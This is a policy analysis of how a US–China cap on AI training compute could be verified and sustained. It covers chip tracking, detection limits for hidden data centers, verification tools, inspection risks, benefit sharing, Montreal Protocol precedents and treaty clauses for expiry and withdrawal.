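Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so no single site has to be large.

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about this step. Under their plan, inspectors would follow every AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and governments would halt production at any factory where inspectors could not do this. The plan relies on a concentrated chip supply chain, including TSMC's dominance of the packaging that AI chips need.

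A self-sufficient rival would undermine half of that assumption. Its factories would still be few, large and expensive, and Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that nobody can build a secret one for advanced chips in the next few years. But the rival's government would have authority over them. Washington and its allies could press TSMC to admit inspectors or stop production, but they could not make SMIC do either. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking as sufficient "as of today" and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

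This also changes their conclusion that inspectors who track every new chip have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. When the rival makes its own chips, any gap in factory monitoring can add to a hidden stock every year, so the search has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

Outsiders can monitor chip factories to some extent without permission. Ansari reports that satellites can reveal the construction of new factories, and that satellite images and electricity data can confirm whether an existing one has shut down. But a factory that has halved its output of AI chips, or moved some capacity from phone processors to AI chips, may look much the same from above. Outsiders can therefore check a promise to close a factory more easily than a promise to limit what it makes.

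The packaging plant is probably the best place in the supply chain to count AI chips. Inspectors who count wafers at the foundry have to guess the yield, which could make their estimate wrong by a factor of two. By the packaging stage, tests have removed most of the faulty processors, and each finished unit is one AI chip.

Inspectors could compare the number of chips that packaging plants report with deliveries of memory. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, suppliers deliver 6.6 million stacks in a year, and the plants report 1 million finished chips. The 600,000 extra stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips. The extra stacks might instead be faulty or in storage, in which case inspectors could ask to see them. The comparison would miss AI chips that use other kinds of memory. Ansari judges that factory inspections need some further research but no fundamentally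 new technology, so the main obstacle is getting permission to inspect.

### What outsiders can find

Private researchers already find many data centers without official help. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers look for candidates in news reports and satellite images, then estimate each site's power and compute from the images, permits and company documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used images to check company announcements about one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Permits and company documents are probably harder to get in China, so outsiders would have to rely more on images there.

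Even a detailed map of a data center may not show who uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that deals to rent compute are sometimes secret. Epoch also thinks the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to estimate how many chips are hard to trace. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch knew the locations of far fewer chips, having identified facilities that held only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined government could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a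 million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

They also estimate how small a data center must be to blend in with other buildings. The last column of the table assumes chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
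|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 9 to 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

Cooling equipment reveals the larger data centers. A 10 MW data center fits on about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of bigger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. Cooling towers are not economic below about 5 MW, so operators of smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as other businesses.

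Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centers in satellite images, and its results fit this pattern. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. But four sites, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, are weak evidence for a precise detection limit.

The data center counts are also rough. They come from a 2023 estimate with 70% confidence, and its authors thought it missed many Chinese sites. Electricity records could narrow the search, but smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 of those mines. A rival could also refuse to share its records.

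Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on a single open-source study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, any of which might stop inspectors before the technical limits do.

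Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the cap on training runs. Four of the compared proposals would ban runs above a set size, from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest to 10^27 in the loosest. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Enforcing a low cap therefore requires much better detection than enforcing a high one.

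The detection limit will also change, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than chips. If new chips do twice as much work for the same electricity, a 10 MW site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese chips currently need more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so a Chinese site with the same amount of compute is somewhat easier to find.

### How missing chips could become a hidden cluster

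Inspectors can estimate the largest hidden stock from the gaps in their own counts:

possible hidden stock = chips missed in the opening inventory + yearly output × share unaccounted for × years

Suppose the rival makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors can account for 97% of them. Up to 30,000 a year could go missing, or 90,000 after three years. If the opening inventory also missed 40,000, the hidden stock could reach 130,000. Running together at 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 22 days. They could be split among 13 sites of 10,000 each, around the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. If inspectors accounted for 99% of output, the hidden stock could reach only 70,000, and the same run would take 41 days.

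These are upper limits, not evidence of cheating. Most missing chips would be broken, in transit or recorded wrongly. Honest errors also partly cancel out. If each year's count could be 30,000 chips too high or too low, and the errors are independent from year to year, the uncertainty after three years is 30,000 × √3, or about 52,000, not 90,000. Errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel out, so a small shortfall that recurs every year deserves more attention than a single large discrepancy.

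The required accuracy rises with the rival's output. To keep the number of unaccounted-for chips at 30,000 a year, inspectors have to account for 97% of chips if the rival makes 1 million a year, and 99.4% if it makes 5 million. Plan A's goal of tracking 98.5% of AI chips would leave 150,000 out of every 10 million outside the system.

Hidden chips need power, buildings, networking and staff before they become a working cluster, and the people who provide these may talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes interviewing data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, setting up whistleblower programs, and monitoring smugglers and the chip repair trade. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine human sources and intercepted communications with infrared images and their own accounts of the chip supply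 chain. None of these methods has a known detection rate, so how much they lower an estimate of the possible hidden stock is a matter of judgment.

### Checking what the chips are doing

For chips at known sites, inspectors can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator reports all the work its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the unconfirmed work has to be too small for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the other 4.4 million could supply about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to break a ban at 10^24 but not one at 10^25. At a site ten times larger, the unconfirmed 5% would be enough to break both.

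Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning the use of thousands of chips for months. Three are technical and use functions built into the chips, taps on the network, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but that a state could get around the technical ones today. The table adds on-site inspectors and lists rerunning declared work separately.

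| Method | Readiness | Would it work on chips the rival designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Ready, but intrusive | Yes |
| Functions built into chips | Up to four years to develop and about four more to spread | Only if the supplier can trust the rival's design |
| Network taps | Designs, with unsolved problems in analyzing the data | Yes |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | Yes, after new tests on those chips |
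| Rerunning declared work | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Yes, if that center has the same chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready, with unknown reliability | Yes |

Functions built into chips could give the most complete record of what the chips compute. But this method is also weakened most when a rival makes its own chips, because the supplier can no longer require the functions as a condition of sale. Ansari warns that developing and deploying them may take about as long as chipmaking stays concentrated. Designers of a long-lasting agreement should therefore put more effort into devices that inspectors can attach to any chip.

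One such device, a network tap, copies data passing between chips, or between the data center and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that gives inspectors only hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

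Their design also addresses the operator's fear of spying by using a passive optical splitter to give the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The operator can then confirm that only hashes leave. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device would not stop undeclared work, but it would make it hard to get the results out of the building, as long as guards and inspectors ensure there is no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

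Power sensors identify the kind of work a chip is doing better than they measure the amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23 hours. Software that had learned only what permitted work looks like detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a test, typically within three seconds. This result depends on an honest recording of the permitted work at the start. The software also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting on them.

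Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a power meter could miss more undeclared computing than the machine's entire declared capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the most it could miss fell to about 6%.

Rerunning work to check it requires a computer that both sides trust, because the operator will not hand its models to a rival and the inspectors will not trust a computer that the operator controls. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center, which both sides examine and which releases little more than a verdict on compliance. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate allowed for training spread over many small sites and for fast progress in algorithms.

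Most of that effort is still to come. IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centers down. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. They favor one measure that needs physical access but only minor changes to existing technology, in which inspectors would limit the speed of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Ansari notes that new training methods need much less communication, so this limit may not work for long.

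### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

Physical access has a cost that better sensors would only partly remove. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt. It has to be high enough that cheating does not pay, which sets a minimum. But more openness also tells the monitoring state more about how to win a conflict. Beyond some maximum, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if

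minimum τ needed for compliance ≤ maximum τ that is safe to allow

Suppose the supplier needs a 70% chance of detecting a breach before it will accept a deal. Satellites and spies give it a 30% chance, and the most access the rival can safely allow to its sites would raise that to 60%. The two sides therefore reach no deal, although both would prefer one to racing. A sensor that raised the chance to 75% without exposing anything more would make a deal possible.

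Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting or dangerous cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see any breach at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. This argument fits reciprocal compute caps less well, because a state that has held back its own AI program may need longer to respond than one that has been racing all along.

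In the historical cases, states resisted inspections that they feared would be used against them or expose their weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections in the rare cases where they expected little harm from them, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

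How much an inspection could reveal beyond compliance depends on what else the data center is used for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on that work to place AI between missiles in silos, which are easy to see and separate from civilian life, and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data center is visible, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and the armed forces. By checking a training run, inspectors might learn how fast the state can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

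Counting chips reveals less than examining what they compute, which is an argument for capping chip stocks or production. But inspectors at a packaging plant would still learn China's output and could work out its yields, which CSIS expects Beijing to keep secret. Before China is self-sufficient, Washington could use those numbers to judge how much a cutoff would hurt. Afterwards they matter less, so China may become more willing to open its factories just as Washington loses the leverage to demand it. An attacker could also use a list of data centers to pick targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

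The United States and China would weigh the risks of inspection differently. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state with a free press and privately owned sites, because outsiders already know more about it. That describes the United States better than China. But American AI companies have valuable models and methods to protect, and reciprocal inspection would mean admitting Chinese inspectors to their data centers.

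Most proposed solutions try to separate evidence of compliance from other information. Daley calls this filterability and adds that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. The hash-only network tap offers this for one channel. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would examine sensitive records, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then have its memory wiped. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would make inspections safer, but a military that relies on AI will need some compute near those sites, and the agreement would have to either open it to inspection or leave it out of the count.

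Daley doubts that filtering can fully solve the problem against a state. Inspectors could combine harmless-looking data with satellite images, hiring records and publications, and future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. If the rival shares less data as a result, doubts about its compliance grow, and the other side's skeptics ask for more access.

Technical evidence cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley suggests that experts from both sides start testing methods together before governments commit themselves to positions. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests,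 but it took them two decades. The United States may have leverage over AI training for only a few more years.

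## Sharing benefits that a self-sufficient rival would not want to lose

Inspectors can tell each side whether the other is keeping to a compute cap, but a rival that makes its own chips also needs a reason to comply. One possible reason is a benefit it receives only while it complies. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. A state can share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money.

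Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are aimed at poorer countries. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats shared technology mainly as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront. China is close to the forefront and can pay for its own data centers, so such aid would hardly influence it. Dennis and colleagues briefly consider a more relevant case, in which a dominant United States offers competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them. They expect this to be harder politically and riskier for security.

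### Three tests for a shared benefit

A benefit can help to hold a compute agreement together if it passes three tests:

- It keeps flowing. One-time concessions fail this test, because the rival has nothing further to lose.
- The supplier can withhold it from a violator, and would not hurt itself too much by doing so.
- It adds little to the rival's capacity for a breakout.

The last test matters because a benefit that speeds up a breakout can make cheating more tempting than if nothing had been shared. In the earlier invented example with a two-year delay, a state that cheats gains 7.2 and later loses 6.4. Suppose that complying also brings a benefit worth 1 a year, which stops when the other side responds. The later losses rise to 9.6, so the state does better by complying. But if the same benefit would speed up a breakout and raise the yearly gain from cheating from 4 to 6, the total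 gain rises to 10.8. Cheating then leaves the state 1.2 ahead, compared with 0.8 without the benefit.

### What China might still want

Access to leading American models would be a real concession. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China off their lists of countries where they offered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Dennis and colleagues. As with rented compute, the provider can close an account within a day. But this access loses its value as Chinese models catch up, just as foreign chips lose theirs as Chinese chips improve.

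Access to advanced models could also help a breakout a great deal. A model that is good at programming and research can improve algorithms or help design chips, and developers can train their own models on its answers. The United States could instead offer older models, or ones built for a narrow purpose such as medical diagnosis, which would be safer to share but less valuable to China.

Technology sharing can also change how close the race is. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model and finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a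 risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that shares too much could therefore start the race it wanted to avoid.

Safety research is easier to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every state has an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

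The same shared interest makes withholding safety research a poor penalty. If China broke the agreement and sped up its AI program, Washington would want that program to be safe more than ever. It also could not take back methods it had already shared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists safety techniques and the prevention of severe misuse among several kinds of cooperation that are largely independent of one another. The two governments could keep safety research separate from the cap, so that it continues during a dispute.

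Scientific and medical results are less useful for a breakout. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how AI agents from two countries could develop a vaccine together without exchanging sensitive genetic or commercial data, using methods that compute on combined data without revealing it. A joint program could keep producing results for years, and the partners could exclude a violator from new projects. Refusing to share a finished vaccine would be much harder to defend, and an outbreak in China could spread to the country that refused. Some biological research could also help someone make a weapon.

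A powerful state may care more about market access. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and lost a case over them at the World Trade Organization. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. The United States could make its own steel, but it did not want to lose foreign customers for its other goods.

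That example is now rather old. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new judges from being appointed, and the United States and China fought a tariff war in 2025. The Associated Press reported that the two countries have since set up a Board of Trade and promised to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, mostly non-sensitive ones such as farm products. Tariff cuts like these could be part of a compute agreement. Either side can reverse them, and they contribute almost nothing to a training run.

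China may also want a say in decisions about the limits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) warns that technologically advanced countries dominate AI governance, and recommends open rule-making and a dispute-settlement procedure like the WTO's. A seat on the body that sets the cap would be worth more to China than a seat on an advisory panel. The members could suspend a violator's vote, but that would give the violator one less reason to stay in the agreement.

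The ratings in the table are judgments, and they assume that the United States is the one sharing.

| Benefit | Does it keep flowing? | Can Washington withhold it? | What it adds to a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to leading models | Yes, while American models are better | Yes, within a day | A lot, if the models can do AI research |
| Model files and training methods | Only with each new release | No, once delivered | The most |
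| Safety research | Yes | Only new results, and at a risk to everyone | Some, since more reliable models are more useful |
| Scientific and medical results | Yes | Partly; finished medicines are hard to refuse | Little, apart from some biology |
| Market access | Yes | Yes, at a cost to American buyers and sellers | Little, though export income can pay for chips |
| Voice in decisions | Yes | Partly | Very little |
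| Assurance against domination | Yes, if China believes it | Only if it is reversible, which makes it harder to believe | Very little |

A rival in an AI race would probably value the benefits in the first two rows most, but they do worst on breakout capacity. Market access does best across the three tests. It has to be worth more to China than what China thinks it could gain by winning the race, and nobody knows whether it is.

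### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of a treaty that countries joined and kept because of what they would otherwise lose. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

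Barrett attributes much of this to two incentives. The first is a ban on trade between members and non-members in the restricted chemicals and products containing them. The members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. It was credible because the ban would serve the members' own interests. Without it, production could move to countries outside the treaty, and the members would lose business without saving much ozone.

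The treaty also pays developing countries' compliance costs through its Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance. The Fund says its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993. By June 2026 it had allocated $4.5 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

The two incentives reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's CFC industry is worth 10 a year if it can sell to the whole world, and proportionally less as buyers join the treaty. Switching to substitutes is worth 4. The country does better to join once members make up more than 60% of the market. If the Fund adds 2 a year, that threshold falls to 40%. Each country that joins shrinks the outside market, so participation can spread without anyone being forced.

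India followed roughly this path. It was planning to produce more CFCs, but joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 as its potential market shrank and the treaty promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The members later extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

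Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which asked violators to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. It could avoid this by insisting on a generous limit for that period, or by missing the target again. A compute agreement would repeat the mistake if its only penalty was a lower future cap for the violator, so it needs a penalty that the other members can impose themselves.

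### When the restricted technology gives military power

Barrett acknowledges that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually favorable. Ozone loss harmed every country, and substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to sell the replacements.

A government that limits its AI compute has no equally good substitute for it, and if its rival cheats, it may lose much more than some sales. Compliance also has to be easier to check than it is under the Montreal Protocol. At their meeting in November 2026, the protocol's members were still discussing a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists measure in the air. They agreed to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more research. A compute agreement might not survive years of such uncertainty, which the ozone treaty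 can tolerate because a leak does its damage slowly.

If China left, a trade ban would also require the remaining members to give up trade with one of the world's largest economies, and China could withhold rare earths in return. The closest equivalent to the Montreal ban would be a narrower agreement among members to buy AI services only from companies in states that keep to the cap. Chinese AI companies would then lose foreign customers if China broke the cap, even if they needed no foreign chips. This would require many other countries to join while the two main powers were still complying, and it would do little about models that anyone can download.

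The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent, although it does concern weapons. Members that renounce nuclear weapons get recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries with the technology are expected to help them. The Multilateral Fund pays countries to move away from the technology that the Montreal Protocol restricts, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers them technology closely related to the weapons they have given up.

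India's 1974 test showed that a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes can make plutonium for a bomb. Iran, a member of the treaty, said its enrichment program was peaceful but enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate about whether this system has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that it failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have" in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

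The nuclear experience is a reason to share the products of advanced AI systems, such as medicines or weather forecasts, before sharing chips or training methods. The distinction is imperfect because a general-purpose model is both a product and a tool for building the next model.

### Assurance against domination

A rival that is satisfied with its share of the benefits may still break the cap because it fears what the United States would do with a large lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. The paper is mainly about preventive war, but the same fear could lead a state to break a compute agreement.

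Partial reassurance may be enough to keep a rival in the agreement. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then use that advantage to dominate others. The rival therefore puts its chance of being dominated at 15%. If domination would mean a loss of 100, its expected loss from staying in the agreement is 15. If breaking out would remove the danger at a loss of only 10, the rival breaks out. If American assurances reduce the 50% to 30%, the expected loss from staying falls to 9, and the rival stays.

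Patell and Guest give two reasons such assurances are hard to make believable. American behavior today is weak evidence of how the country would act with far more power. New people in office, or the power itself, can also change American intentions.

Spending money to show goodwill does not solve either problem. A government that secretly planned to dominate others would also pay, since it has even more to gain from being left alone in the meantime. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but in their model it has to satisfy

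penalty ≥ what an aggressive government would gain from domination

The amount at stake could be more than any government would risk. If AI made the economy grow enormously, a penalty that looks huge today might also seem trivial later.

One proposal is to start with several modest measures together, since none would be convincing alone. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and close the exceptions that let presidents delay or restrict notice of covert action. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, though existing training methods do not reliably make models follow them.

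A stronger and more speculative measure would put American chips in escrow, with the United States keeping a large number of them in a country it does not control and using them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Plan A's data centers in Mongolia would serve a similar purpose. But an aggressive United States might capture the chips by force, and adversaries would still have to check that the United States had no secret data centers elsewhere.

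Patell and Guest conclude that assurance is very difficult if adversaries are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. They think it is more feasible in the realistic case where adversaries are uncertain. A compute cap would itself help reassure them by making such an advantage less likely.

How the United States organizes its AI development would matter too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. It describes Chinese participation as unlikely, but suggests that the project could make verifiable commitments to reassure outsiders and could accept inspections. A single project would be easier to inspect than many companies, though China might see it as a bid for dominance.

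Assurances about sharing benefits conflict with the need to withhold those benefits from a violator. A permanent guarantee is the most believable assurance, but Washington could not withdraw it if China broke the cap. Holding chips in escrow could reduce this conflict if the agreement returned them to American control after a confirmed Chinese breach. China would have to give similar assurances as it caught up, but Patell and Guest leave the case in which both countries give assurances to future research.

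### Whether payments invite more demands

Critics of benefit sharing can object that a rival paid for restraint will threaten to leave whenever it wants more. Payments can also backfire. Barrett gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which let factories earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. Eliminating the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Paying China for each AI chip it did not make would create the same problem, because China could build factories to be paid for leaving them idle.

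The Multilateral Fund has mostly avoided this. It pays developing countries' costs of complying. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much they need, and the members then negotiate the total. From 1994 to 2023, each three-year budget was between $450 million and $573 million, not adjusted for inflation. The budget rose to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, as developing countries started to limit HFCs.

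allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations that the experts estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. Donors evidently can refuse large requests, but countries that doubt the money will arrive may do less to comply.

The Fund deals mostly with countries that could not threaten the donors' security. China could press harder for more. Patell and Guest also worry that an adversary that knows the United States can make binding promises may try to extract unreasonable ones. They recommend limiting such promises to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. They also argue that the United States adopts restraint to make a very damaging war less likely, not as a gift to adversaries.

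A benefit that China would lose by leaving the agreement also makes its threat to leave less credible. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 a year to China and leaving is worth 4. If China threatens to leave unless it gets more, it is bluffing, and the United States can refuse. If the value of leaving rises to 6, the threat is credible, and the United States has to decide whether keeping China in the agreement is worth offering more.

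## Writing clauses for review, adjustment, expiry and withdrawal

A compute agreement can set out what happens as the rival's chip industry grows. Without such terms, a government that comes to dislike its cap can only put up with it or break the agreement. Clauses in the agreement can give it other choices, such as new talks on a fixed date or a lawful way to leave. But these clauses rarely help both sides equally, and each creates a deadline or a measurement that somebody can exploit.

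### How treaties allow for change

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the typical agreement has a limited duration and that 96% have some kind of flexibility. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, another chapter of the same book, finds that 70% let members withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its obligations in specified circumstances. Only 13 agreements have no end date, no withdrawal terms and no escape clause.

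*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) explains end dates as a form of insurance. Governments can't be sure how the gains from an agreement will be divided, and some would refuse to sign if a bad bargain could bind them forever. According to the paper, states use limited durations more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when renegotiation is harder. One of its cases is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent, but countries without nuclear weapons resisted, and the two sides settled on 25 years followed by a vote on whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

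In Koremenos's earlier model, *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001), the parties learn from experience who is gaining from the agreement and then renegotiate. This works less well when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties learn less. AI progress has many causes besides compute, so after three years under a cap, both governments might still not know how much the cap had slowed their progress.

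The sample contains only agreements that took effect, so it can't show how many negotiations failed for lack of a good exit clause. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions also affect how long agreements last.

A bigger difficulty in applying this theory to chips is that both sides may want a short agreement if neither knows who will gain, but a short one favors China if both expect China to grow stronger. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state expecting to gain power gives something up by accepting terms that make it harder to leave. It will therefore often ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out.

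In the invented bargaining example, an exit cost of 6 was barely enough to save the deal and left almost nothing to compensate the rival for accepting it. With an exit cost of 10, the rival could credibly offer the supplier 64, and since the supplier needs only 60, the rival could keep the other 4. A severe exit clause may therefore be easier to agree on than a moderate one, if the rival believes it will share in the gain.

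### Five clauses and their deadlines

| Clause | Whom it protects | What it encourages before a deadline | How a party can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled renegotiation | Whoever has gained strength since the last talks | Building up to bargain from a better position | Rejecting every proposal because the existing terms suit it |
| Automatic adjustment | Both sides, if the measurement is sound | Pushing the measured number above or below the trigger | Misreporting, or building capacity so that it counts |
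| Fixed expiry | A state that fears a bad bargain or expects better terms later | Preparing to race when the limits end | Waiting out the limits while preparing legally |
| Withdrawal with notice | A state facing an unforeseen danger; the notice protects those who stay | Giving notice just before a cutoff date | Threatening to leave in order to win concessions |
| Penalties that return automatically | A state that fears others will block punishment | Using the power before it lapses | Invoking it on a pretext |

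A fixed end date can weaken compliance years before it arrives. In the earlier example, a state that cheated gained 4 before the other side responded a year later, then lost 2 a year compared with complying. If both governments expect to race once the agreement expires, only the losses before that date count. With five years left, those losses are worth about 4.7, so the state does better by complying. With four years left, they are worth only 3.9, so it does better by cheating. *Networked Nonproliferation* cites Koremenos's finding that about half of security treaties have a limited duration, averaging five years. With the numbers in this example, a compute agreement of that length would give states a reason to cheat after its first year.

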